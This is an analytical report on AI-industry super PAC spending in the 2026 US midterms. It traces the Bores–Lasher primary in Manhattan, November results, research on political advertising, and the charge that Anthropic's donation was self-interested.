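Public First Action's own advertisements were mostly about technology. They praised Blackburn on children's safety, Gottheimer on AI safeguards and Donalds on preemption. The super PACs' advertisements varied more. The one for Ricketts was about keeping AI chips away from China, but none of those for Foushee mentioned AI, according to The Nation (2026). They presented her as an opponent of Trump and of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. The article's author works with Justice Democrats, a group that supported Allam.

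Leading the Future's advertisements were often no more informative. In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. The Tech Oversight Project's *Elections 2026* (2026), a library of advertisements by AI super PACs and related nonprofits, had more than 175 entries by August. Researchers told Jenkins that most of the advertisements did not discuss AI as an issue.

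The super PACs were free to use whichever message won the most votes, and few people choose a member of Congress because of AI.

Carson has argued that voters' worries about the cost of living cannot be separated from technology policy, according to a summary of his remarks by Political Bytes (2026). He said people wonder whether the economy works for them or only for tech billionaires. That is a fair defence of advertisements about prices and jobs, but it does not explain why a group concerned with AI safety would advertise about immigration enforcement.

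Candidates who win with such advertisements cannot claim that voters chose them to regulate AI. But Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf. The network could therefore gain influence in Congress without persuading voters about AI.

### Objections from left and right

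Critics on the left tend to see the Public First network as another part of the AI industry. The Nation complained that the AI lobby had "bankrolled" Foushee when her job was to help write the industry's rules. Allam said of Jobs and Democracy that "they think we can't see right through it". Many of these critics care more about data centres than about rules for frontier developers, so a candidate who supports everything the network wants on transparency can still disappoint them.

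Republican resistance has centered more on the kind of regulation the network wants than on particular candidates. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A Republican who defended state AI laws could expect a low score. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding those laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

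Newly elected members have little power over what their leaders bring to a vote, which is a problem for the network's Republican strategy. Roberts pointed out that the effect on policy would depend mainly on which party controlled the House and which committees the new members joined.

Chris Stewart responds to such objections by saying that AI oversight "isn't a partisan issue". Carson promised in June that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

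Carson's promise is a good reason to support someone like Bores, who had written an AI law and faced millions of dollars in attacks for it. It is a much weaker reason to spend money on Mealer or to praise Donalds when Leading the Future was already supporting him. Neither Donalds's campaign nor Public First Action responded when Jenkins asked for comment.

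## Following one race: Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

On June 23, 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district chose Micah Lasher over Alex Bores by about four percentage points. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million attacking Bores, while the Public First network had spent at least $13.2 million supporting him, more than on all its other candidates combined. Lasher also favoured AI regulation, so it isn't clear that either network won.

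### The district and the candidates

The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. It has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*), so the Democratic primary effectively decides the seat.

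Jerry Nadler had represented the West Side for decades when a new map added the East Side to his district in 2022. That forced him into a primary against Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's long-serving member, which he won. When Nadler decided to retire, most people expected another contest between the East Side and the West Side, according to City & State's *There’s a lot of money* (2026).

Bores, a 35-year-old computer scientist, represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly. He had worked for Palantir and says he quit over its immigration enforcement work for the first Trump administration. He entered the race in October 2025 and promised to regulate AI in Congress as he had in Albany, where he co-wrote the RAISE Act.

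Lasher, 44, had represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly for less than two years. He had previously worked for Nadler, handled state legislation for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and directed policy for Governor Kathy Hochul. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that he presented himself as the most experienced candidate. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026).

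Two of the other six candidates were much better known at first. Jack Schlossberg is a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway is a former Republican lawyer who became a prominent critic of Trump.

Bores and Lasher differed little on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Leading the Future attacked only Bores. According to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), the group had opposed his original version of the act and accepted the milder one that became law, but still called his views extreme.

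### How the spending grew

Leading the Future began spending through Think Big, its Democratic arm, months before anyone came to Bores's defence. Each row gives the running totals that reporters or trackers had published by that date.

| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,208 |
| April | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
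| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.50 million |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| Final | $8.1 million | $17.4 million to $19.4 million |

Until April, groups opposing Bores had spent at least twice as much as groups supporting him. By early June his supporters had spent more, partly because new groups had joined them. Transformer listed $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy (the Public First network's Democratic arm), $1.90 million from You Can Push Back and $581,549 from DREAM NYC. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, funded You Can Push Back. An Anthropic employee gave most of DREAM NYC's early money, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026).

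Most of the money for Bores came very late in the race. Jobs and Democracy had reported spending $3.9 million by June 9, and its final total is at least $9 million higher. It filed some reports late, so its purchases may have been spread out a little more than the filings indicate. In the last full week before the vote, it was paying for television and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a billboard truck, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*.

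### Settling the totals

Published totals for the race run from $21.3 million to more than $39 million, mainly because they include different committees. This table gives the best available figure for each large committee and for two smaller ones that supported Bores.

| Committee | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | $13.2 million to $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million to $3.5 million |
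| DREAM NYC | For Bores | At least $0.6 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | About $0.3 million |
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Stand for New York | For Lasher | $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | More than $3 million |

Sledge's $21.3 million for the two main networks matches the sum of Think Big's $8.1 million and the lower figure for Jobs and Democracy. WYSU's figure of more than $23 million for groups linked to the two companies matches the sum using the higher figure. A photo caption in the WYSU story still gives $15 million, probably because NPR updated the text after the primary but not the caption. Totals of $27 million to $28 million, such as the $27.83 million from The Verge (2026), also include the other super PACs that supported Bores. Campbell and Wuthmann's $39 million covers all outside spending, including Bloomberg's.

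The range for Jobs and Democracy is harder to resolve because Transformer and Citation Needed have different counts. One possible reason for the gap is that Citation Needed's list of June purchases contains duplicates. A digital purchase of $294,142 appears six times between June 15 and 17, and one of $114,285 appears five times on June 16. The committee could have bought the same advertising package repeatedly or reported a purchase more than once. Between June 12 and 18, entries that repeat an earlier amount for the same kind of advertising total about $2.5 million, more than the gap between the two counts. The list does not show which entries, if any, are duplicates, so the range is safer than either figure.

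Bores said on election night that "AI oligarchs" had spent more than $10 million to make an example of the race. Leading the Future's backers had reportedly pledged that much, but Think Big's filings show about $2 million less in spending.

Other large sums also went into the race. Bloomberg put $10 million into Stand for New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide. Nuestro PAC, a group that says it represents Latino interests, reported $1.75 million of advertising against Lasher on June 8 alone. City & State suspected a link to the AI dispute, on the thin evidence that one of Nuestro's donors had recently received money from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In total, outside groups spent roughly $20 million to $22 million in ways that helped Bores and $18 million in ways that helped Lasher, a much smaller gap than in the AI spending alone.

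### What the advertisements said

One early attack was about AI policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Others were about immigration. By April, mailers were telling voters that Bores, a former Palantir employee, was a hypocrite for wanting to abolish ICE.

Bores had already sent the super PAC a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one of its advertisements made false statements. City & State (2026) reported on January 26 that the group was not backing down.

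The immigration attack made tactical sense, since Democratic voters in Manhattan were far more likely to be angry about ICE than about state AI rules. It was also rather cynical. Brown and colleagues noted that Leading the Future's own donors included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A voter who saw only those mailers would not have known that the group's real objection to Bores was his work on AI.

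By June the message had changed again, and a Think Big advertisement said corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told Brown and colleagues that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress.

The advertisements for Bores focused on his attackers. In one, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC funded by Trump's biggest donors and "designed to destroy Alex Bores". DREAM NYC paid for one about Think Big's donors, and another presented Bores as a champion of the working class. On both sides, the advertisements that reporters described focused more on funders than on the RAISE Act's requirements.

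Micah Lasher had little need to discuss AI. His campaign promoted his law to keep ICE out of schools and hospitals, his bill on redistricting and his legislation to "get dark money out of politics". Bloomberg's mailers praised Lasher's experience. Bloomberg's $10 million was in tension with Lasher's promise to stop the wealthy from buying elections, though it was not dark money, because Bloomberg gave openly.

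The spending was visible in the commercials during a televised debate on June 4. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, counted five commercials in one break, three of them about Bores. The first of those three attacked him, and the next two supported him.

### How Bores used the attacks

Bores made the attacks central to his campaign. He told City & State that the Trump donors behind them were "clarifying to voters" in a race where every candidate promised to fight Trump. At the debate he said he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors" and apparently to his opponents too.

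The attacks also brought Bores money. Larsen told Brown and colleagues in a statement that he decided to spend about $3.5 million because OpenAI had threatened to "make examples of candidates" who wanted sensible rules. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the attacks as a reason to support Bores.

By early June, employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had made 122 donations to Bores totaling about $357,000, by Transformer's count. OpenAI employees gave $57,500 of that, while their company's president was a leading donor to the network attacking Bores. Some of these people would surely have supported Bores anyway because he wrote the RAISE Act, so the attacks don't explain all of the donations.

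### The polls and the result

Nearly every early poll came from a campaign or group with a stake in the race. The March figures below come from City & State and from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The result, with 98% of ballot scanners reporting, comes from City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

| Source | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
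|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, March | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future, March | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Bores campaign, March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Result, June 23 | 35% | 39% | 11% | 6% |

A poll for Conway's campaign, probably from February, was in line with Leading the Future's poll, with Bores at 11% and Schlossberg at 25%. Each network publicised the poll that suited it. Brad Carson said that after nearly $2 million of attacks "he's leading the primary". The poll supporting that claim had Bores one point ahead, effectively a tie, and he trailed Schlossberg in his own campaign's poll.

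In March, Lasher was already well ahead in the prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Bores and Lasher were the front-runners by mid-June. According to the forum appeal, the markets put Bores's chances at 41% that month.

Schlossberg lost about half his support between March and June, while Bores and Lasher both gained. Lasher gained more than Bores whichever poll is used as the starting point. Lasher rose 20 points and Bores 15 from Public First Action's poll, 25 and 16 from the Bores campaign's, and 33 and 24 from Leading the Future's.

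### Why Bores lost

The Washington Examiner wrote that the millions spent for and against Bores helped Lasher win. That could be true. If a little over 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, Bores would have won, and more than five months of hostile advertising could easily have lost him that many votes. But the margin was so small that Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's money or a good debate answer could also have decided the race.

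Others think the attacks backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". No poll in the table is early enough to check the single-digit claim. Calvin's explanation also leaves out Lasher, who climbed even faster without any such backlash. Little-known candidates usually gain support as voters begin to pay attention, which may explain much of Bores's rise.

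Still, Leading the Future would probably have done better to leave Bores alone. The attack ads may well have cost him votes, but they also brought him national attention, an enemy his voters disliked, Larsen's money and probably most of the $13 million or more from Jobs and Democracy. Without the ads, he would have been one of two state legislators with similar views on AI, and Nadler and Bloomberg backed the other.

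By the end, the super PACs supporting Bores had spent more than twice as much as Think Big, which made it harder to present him as an underdog fighting tech money. Lasher used this against Bores almost as soon as the June debate began, saying he was telling voters only "half the story" and bringing up Anthropic and the "crypto billionaire". Schlossberg told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

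Bores replied that the fight was between two ideologies, not two companies. Carson gave much the same answer, and told Brown and colleagues that his group had raised $30 million from nonprofit organisations before Anthropic gave anything. No published poll measured whether support from AI donors put voters off, but two rivals evidently thought it would.

If Public First Action respected the restriction on Anthropic's gift, none of that money paid for advertisements about Bores. Voters still heard that Anthropic was buying the seat, so the restriction did little to keep the company's name out of the race.

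Local support best explains the result. Lasher represented the Upper West Side, which has many Democratic primary voters, and had won over some Democratic clubs on the East Side. The retiring congressman, the governor and a former mayor supported him. City & State wrote in April that he had the edge on paper, and prediction markets favoured him before either AI network had spent $2 million. Rogelberg described Lasher's win as the expected result.

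Bloomberg's super PAC had spent $4.3 million by April, more than both AI networks combined at that point. His endorsement and his money arrived together, and nobody can say how far Lasher would have got with the endorsement alone, so the result shouldn't be treated as a victory for local politics over big money.

### Whether the industry won

City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026), a repost of a Verge article, called the contest "a draw". The industry gained very little on policy, since it spent $8.1 million to stop one supporter of the RAISE Act and voters chose another. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Stan notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

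Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The group may also have seen little point in celebrating when the seat was about to go to a co-sponsor of the same law.

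The result is also awkward for the Public First network. Six days before the vote, Carson said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If Carson was right, the network spent more than half of its super PACs' advertising money on a race between two candidates who would probably vote the same way on AI.

The best defence of that spending is that its main aim went beyond one vote in the House. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that one junior member was unlikely to have much influence on AI legislation. She expected whichever side won to use the victory to threaten other candidates.

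On that measure, Leading the Future got part of what it wanted, because it had promised to go after the best-known author of a state AI law and he lost. But other legislators could also see that he had received more than $17 million of help and nearly won. At least one, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. Axios reported that Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, had criticised AI super PACs before winning his state Senate race on the day Bores lost.

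Adam Kovacevich, the trade group head, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Bores's defeat meant it could not. Bores had promised to be one of the few members of Congress who understood the technology well enough to regulate it, and would probably have made AI his main subject. After his win, Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, Rogelberg reported, but AI had been a much smaller part of his campaign.

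## Measuring what the spending achieved in the November election

On November 3, 2026, Democrats supported by the Public First network won their races, and most of the Republicans it supported in contested seats lost. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general elections it spent in. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, and both records are about what anyone would have expected if neither network had spent anything.

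Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its $40 million on elections, so the results mostly measure what other donors' money bought.

### How the candidates did

Gage lists results for nine of the Public First network's candidates. Four Democrats won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Four Republicans lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. The fifth Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, kept his seat.

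The network's spending probably contributed little to Ricketts's win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes an unexpectedly hard contest against an independent, Dan Osborn. The network had spent $263,000 on Ricketts in his primary, while the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election. Marques lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the district's new boundaries favoured Republicans.

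Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Gage reports that the network spent $3.2 million on Graham according to FEC records and $4.8 million according to press reports. Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) wrote in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham was not an outstanding champion of AI and that the industry was desperate to keep its allies.

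The network's two other losing candidates were also Republicans. Stan reported that its Republican arm spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district. White found that it spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary in North Carolina's 1st.

Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Gage credits it with only one winner outside a safe seat, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in Florida. The Public First network had spent about $1.6 million to get Singer nominated.

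Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Brad Carson said "We showed our might". The first statement fairly describes Leading the Future's results in competitive races, but the Republicans Public First backed did almost as badly. Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and pointed to 2028.

### Why a win rate misleads

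A super PAC can improve its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who are certain to win. Those candidates may be grateful, but the money has not changed who sits in Congress.

After the election, Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were expected to be close. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

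The two AI networks had equally flattering records in the primaries. CNBC reported that by early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 28 races, and Bores was the only Public First network candidate to lose.

Totals that combine industries can also mislead. White counted 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race alone. Without Ohio, the losing total falls to less than $11 million, well below the winning total, so the combined figures are of little use for judging AI money.

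A few days before the vote, the share of AI super PAC money in contested general elections was only 5%, which Sledge interpreted as a retreat from an angry public. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout".

That explanation fits Leading the Future better than it fits the Public First network, which had concentrated on primaries since February. Most of the spending counted in the network's November win rate therefore went toward winning nominations months earlier.

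### The Public First network's record by party and seat

In *Election results*, White treats a race as competitive if it is rated a toss-up or as leaning to one party. She lists races where crypto or AI super PACs spent money in the general election, and three of them involved the network's candidates. The table's second row adds five other contests between the parties. Its standard is looser than White's because it includes Mealer's and De La Cruz's districts, which Texas Republicans had drawn to favour their party.

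| Type of race | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive by White's standard | 1 of 1 (Rutinel) | 1 of 2 (Ricketts won, Marques lost) | 2 of 3 |
| Other contests between the parties | 2 of 2 (Brooks, Poindexter) | 0 of 3 (De La Cruz, Mealer, Singer) | 2 of 5 |
| Safe for the candidate's party | 2 of 2 (Gottheimer, Wiener) | None | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

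The table leaves out Colin Allred, Valerie Foushee, John Cowan, Kevin Hern and Celeste Maloy, who all ran in places that lean heavily toward their own party. If all five won, the record would rise from 6 of 10 to 11 of 15. The network could therefore report a success rate of 50% for contested races, 60% for the whole table or 73% with these five added, even though its money achieved the same thing in each case.

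The result is much worse when measured in dollars. The three super PACs spent $26.4 million on advertising, and about $20.1 million of it, or 76%, supported candidates who lost. Of that, $15 million supported Alex Bores, who lost his New York primary in June, and the other $5.1 million supported the four defeated Republicans. Only $1.7 million, or 6% of the total, supported the winners of contested races (Brooks, Poindexter, Ricketts and Rutinel).

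The dollar figure is biased too, because one expensive race dominates it. It also counts the money spent on Republicans as wasted, although all four won their primaries, which were mainly what the network was paying for. But a nomination is of little use to a group that wants votes in Congress if the nominee then loses.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats had taken at least seven Republican Senate seats by the next morning, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). One was in Kansas, where the party had not won a Senate race since 1932. Later counts put the party's House gains at more than 40 seats. The Public First network had helped the Democrat in only a handful of those districts.

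Party alone predicts nearly all of the results above. The two networks' candidates ran in ten races between a Democrat and a Republican, and the Democrat won all ten. These were the seven such races in the table, plus South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st. Ricketts's race is not among the ten because his opponent was an independent.

In 2024, when Republicans did well nationally, Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed credit for his defeat. In 2026, when the political climate had changed, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. The two results suggest that Fairshake's claim deserved more scepticism than it received, though they do not prove that the advertising had no effect in either year.

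The network's best claim to have affected a general election is in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent about $600,000 attacking the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had also spent $977,000 in the primary supporting Evans's eventual opponent, Rutinel, who may have needed that help to become the nominee. In the general election, Rutinel faced a vulnerable Republican in a year when dozens of Republicans lost.

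### How much voters cared about AI

In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described this as a majority calling data centres "a top issue", which goes further than the poll. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voters could evidently name several major factors, so the 56% figure does not show how many voted differently because of AI.

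The polling firm Blue Rose had ranked AI far down its list of issues. This is consistent with the exit poll if people rarely think of AI first but call it important when asked.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who feared higher electricity bills would have given the same answer as one who feared that AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon. The frontier laws address only the second of these risks.

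It is also unclear whether AI pushed voters towards the Democrats. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reported that NBC's respondents cared most about economic issues and preferred Democrats on nearly every subject. An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That lead is less striking because voters preferred Democrats on most issues, and Climate Power wanted to show that data centres helped the party.

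Opposition to data centres is much easier to demonstrate. Ten states had 41 local measures on them, and 40 went against the industry. *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives* (Teale, 2026) reports the same near-total defeat; the exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

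Ballot measures on data centres usually arise where residents are already worried about a project, so the places that voted on them were not a random sample of the country. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

Anger over data centres probably helped candidates who wanted to regulate AI, but the Public First network can claim little credit for this, because the anger would have helped them anyway. Reports of the network's questionnaire for candidates do not mention data centres. According to Trapnell, voters complained about water, electricity, land and noise.

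### What research says about political advertising

Election results do not show how much of the outcome the advertisements caused, and the conflicting polls of the Bores race that the networks shared with Transformer are little better as evidence. Experiments are more reliable because researchers choose at random who sees an advertisement, so the people who see it do not otherwise differ systematically from those who do not.

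*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports one of the few large field experiments on television advertising. Early in 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let the researchers choose at random when and how heavily its ads would run in different parts of the state. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. A week of heavy television advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week later.

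Other experiments find smaller effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in total. On average, an advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. But most people already had strong opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and far fewer know anything about a first-time House candidate.

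*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the average persuasive effect in a general election was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot follow a party label. Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television.

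General-election advertising can still move votes, though. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied results from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising moved more votes in contests for lower offices than in presidential ones. The research as a whole supports the Public First network's decision to spend mostly on primaries, where many voters have not heard of the candidates and cannot use party labels to choose between them.

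The Texas experiment gives a generous estimate of how much the network's money might have helped its candidates in three primary runoffs. Suppose the network's advertisements gained its candidate five points in each race, and that those votes would otherwise have gone to the opponent.

| Runoff | Actual result | Result without the five points |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Mealer, Texas 9th | 69% to 31% | 64% to 36% |
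| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas 35th | 58% to 42% | 53% to 47% |
| Colin Allred, Texas 33rd | 55% to 45% | 50% to 50% |

Even if the network's spending was worth five points to each candidate, Mealer and De La Cruz would have won without it. Allred's runoff would have been a tie, but the network spent just $400,000 on him in the expensive Dallas market, which probably gained him much less than five points. As a former House member, he was already familiar to many voters. The network probably didn't decide any of the three runoffs, although its earlier spending may have helped Mealer and De La Cruz reach them.

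If attack ads persuaded 1% of voters in Colorado's 8th district to switch from Evans to Rutinel in November, they changed the gap between the candidates by two percentage points. A shift of that size could have decided a very close race, but it would not have changed the outcome of a comfortable win.

### The groups that only attacked

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also favoured stricter AI rules, but they aimed to punish politicians they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, which AI workers and two education unions support, describes its goal as making AI money "politically toxic". Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls these groups "AI Populists" because they object mainly to who controls the technology.

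By Gage's count, all 11 general-election targets of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost. Tomorrow Together opposed Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, along with four House Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely of Arizona and Jimmy Gomez of California. Husted is on both lists, so the groups opposed ten different candidates.

Nine of the ten were Republicans. A group that picks vulnerable Republicans in a strong Democratic year can have a perfect record even if its advertisements change no votes. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. Husted also faced Brown, a well-known former senator who called him "the face of data centers" and made the issue central to his campaign.

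Gomez's defeat is more informative because he is a Democrat, so the Democratic wave cannot explain it. Still, he nearly lost the same seat in 2022, and one race is not enough to show that the strategy works.

The groups spent modestly by the standards of the AI dispute. Axios reported that Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 in July, and the group later spent $612,000 against Buckhout. If politicians believe that accepting AI money will attract an opponent who can use it against them, a few cheap campaigns could reduce the value of Leading the Future's much larger fund. Buckhout, Flint and Feely are the best examples for convincing politicians of that risk, because Leading the Future had supported all three.

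An attack strategy offers less to a Republican who wants to regulate AI, because that lawmaker needs help in a primary and a group closely tied to Democrats would be an awkward ally. Public First's approach did badly in November, but it may still be useful in 2027, when Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.

### Effects on politicians

AI super PACs hope that a few victories will frighten politicians in other races. That threat looked weaker after November. Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, but it then lost the competitive general elections it spent on. Fairshake, whose strategy it had copied, failed to stop Brown.

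Few candidates seem to have been frightened into silence. Even after Bores lost, Axios saw no sign that future candidates would retreat from supporting AI safety. By the autumn, many candidates were openly attacking the technology industry. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

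Some politicians may have quietly dropped an AI bill or softened a speech because a super PAC threatened them. Detecting this would require comparing what legislators did before and after such threats, and there are too few public examples to do that.

In an article reposted by Encode, Carson said he would welcome another fight like the New York race because "it raised AI safety as a salient issue". Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin, saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

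Carson has a point, since few House primaries attract so much national coverage. But data centres were the subject that spread through other campaigns. An NPR analysis published in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned them. That is far more than the Public First super PACs spent on all their advertising.

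Local anger is a better explanation than AI super PAC spending for why candidates in both parties campaigned on data centres. By August, candidates on each side were accusing opponents of ignoring communities' concerns, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres.

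Leading the Future itself changed its public position more noticeably when it endorsed the RAISE Act. Josh Vlasto cited that endorsement to CNBC as proof that the group did not oppose state laws, though it still wanted a national framework. Organised opposition from Public First may have made a purely anti-regulation position harder to maintain, but polls, OpenAI's own policy changes and protests by its staff were also adding pressure.

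The evidence that the spending changed positions in Congress is weaker still. The main bipartisan proposals on frontier AI appeared in June and July, before anyone knew how the election would turn out. In Fortune, Kovacevich suggested that technology companies might have little influence on the legislation, because Democrats were likely to take control of Congress and pursue AI rules anyway.

The November wins could matter more than their number suggests, because Congress will gain two sponsors of major state AI laws, Rutinel and Wiener. Public First Action and its super PACs spent about $1.1 million against the two candidates' opponents, compared with $15 million supporting Bores.

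The network backed Mealer, but Mealer's loss may have helped its cause. Mealer would likely have voted for the White House's version of preemption, which the network opposed.

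## Weighing the charge that the donation was self-interested

Critics have accused Anthropic of using AI safety to hold back its competitors, improve its reputation and buy influence. The transparency rules it supported in February 2026 were a poor way to hold back competitors, because their heaviest duties fall on companies that can easily afford them. Export controls and limits on copying models would help its business much more. The draft bill that leaked in October is the best evidence of self-interest, but it suggests Anthropic was trying to limit its own regulation more than to burden its rivals.

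### Who made the charge

David Sacks made the best-known accusation on October 14, 2025, four months before the first gift. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media.

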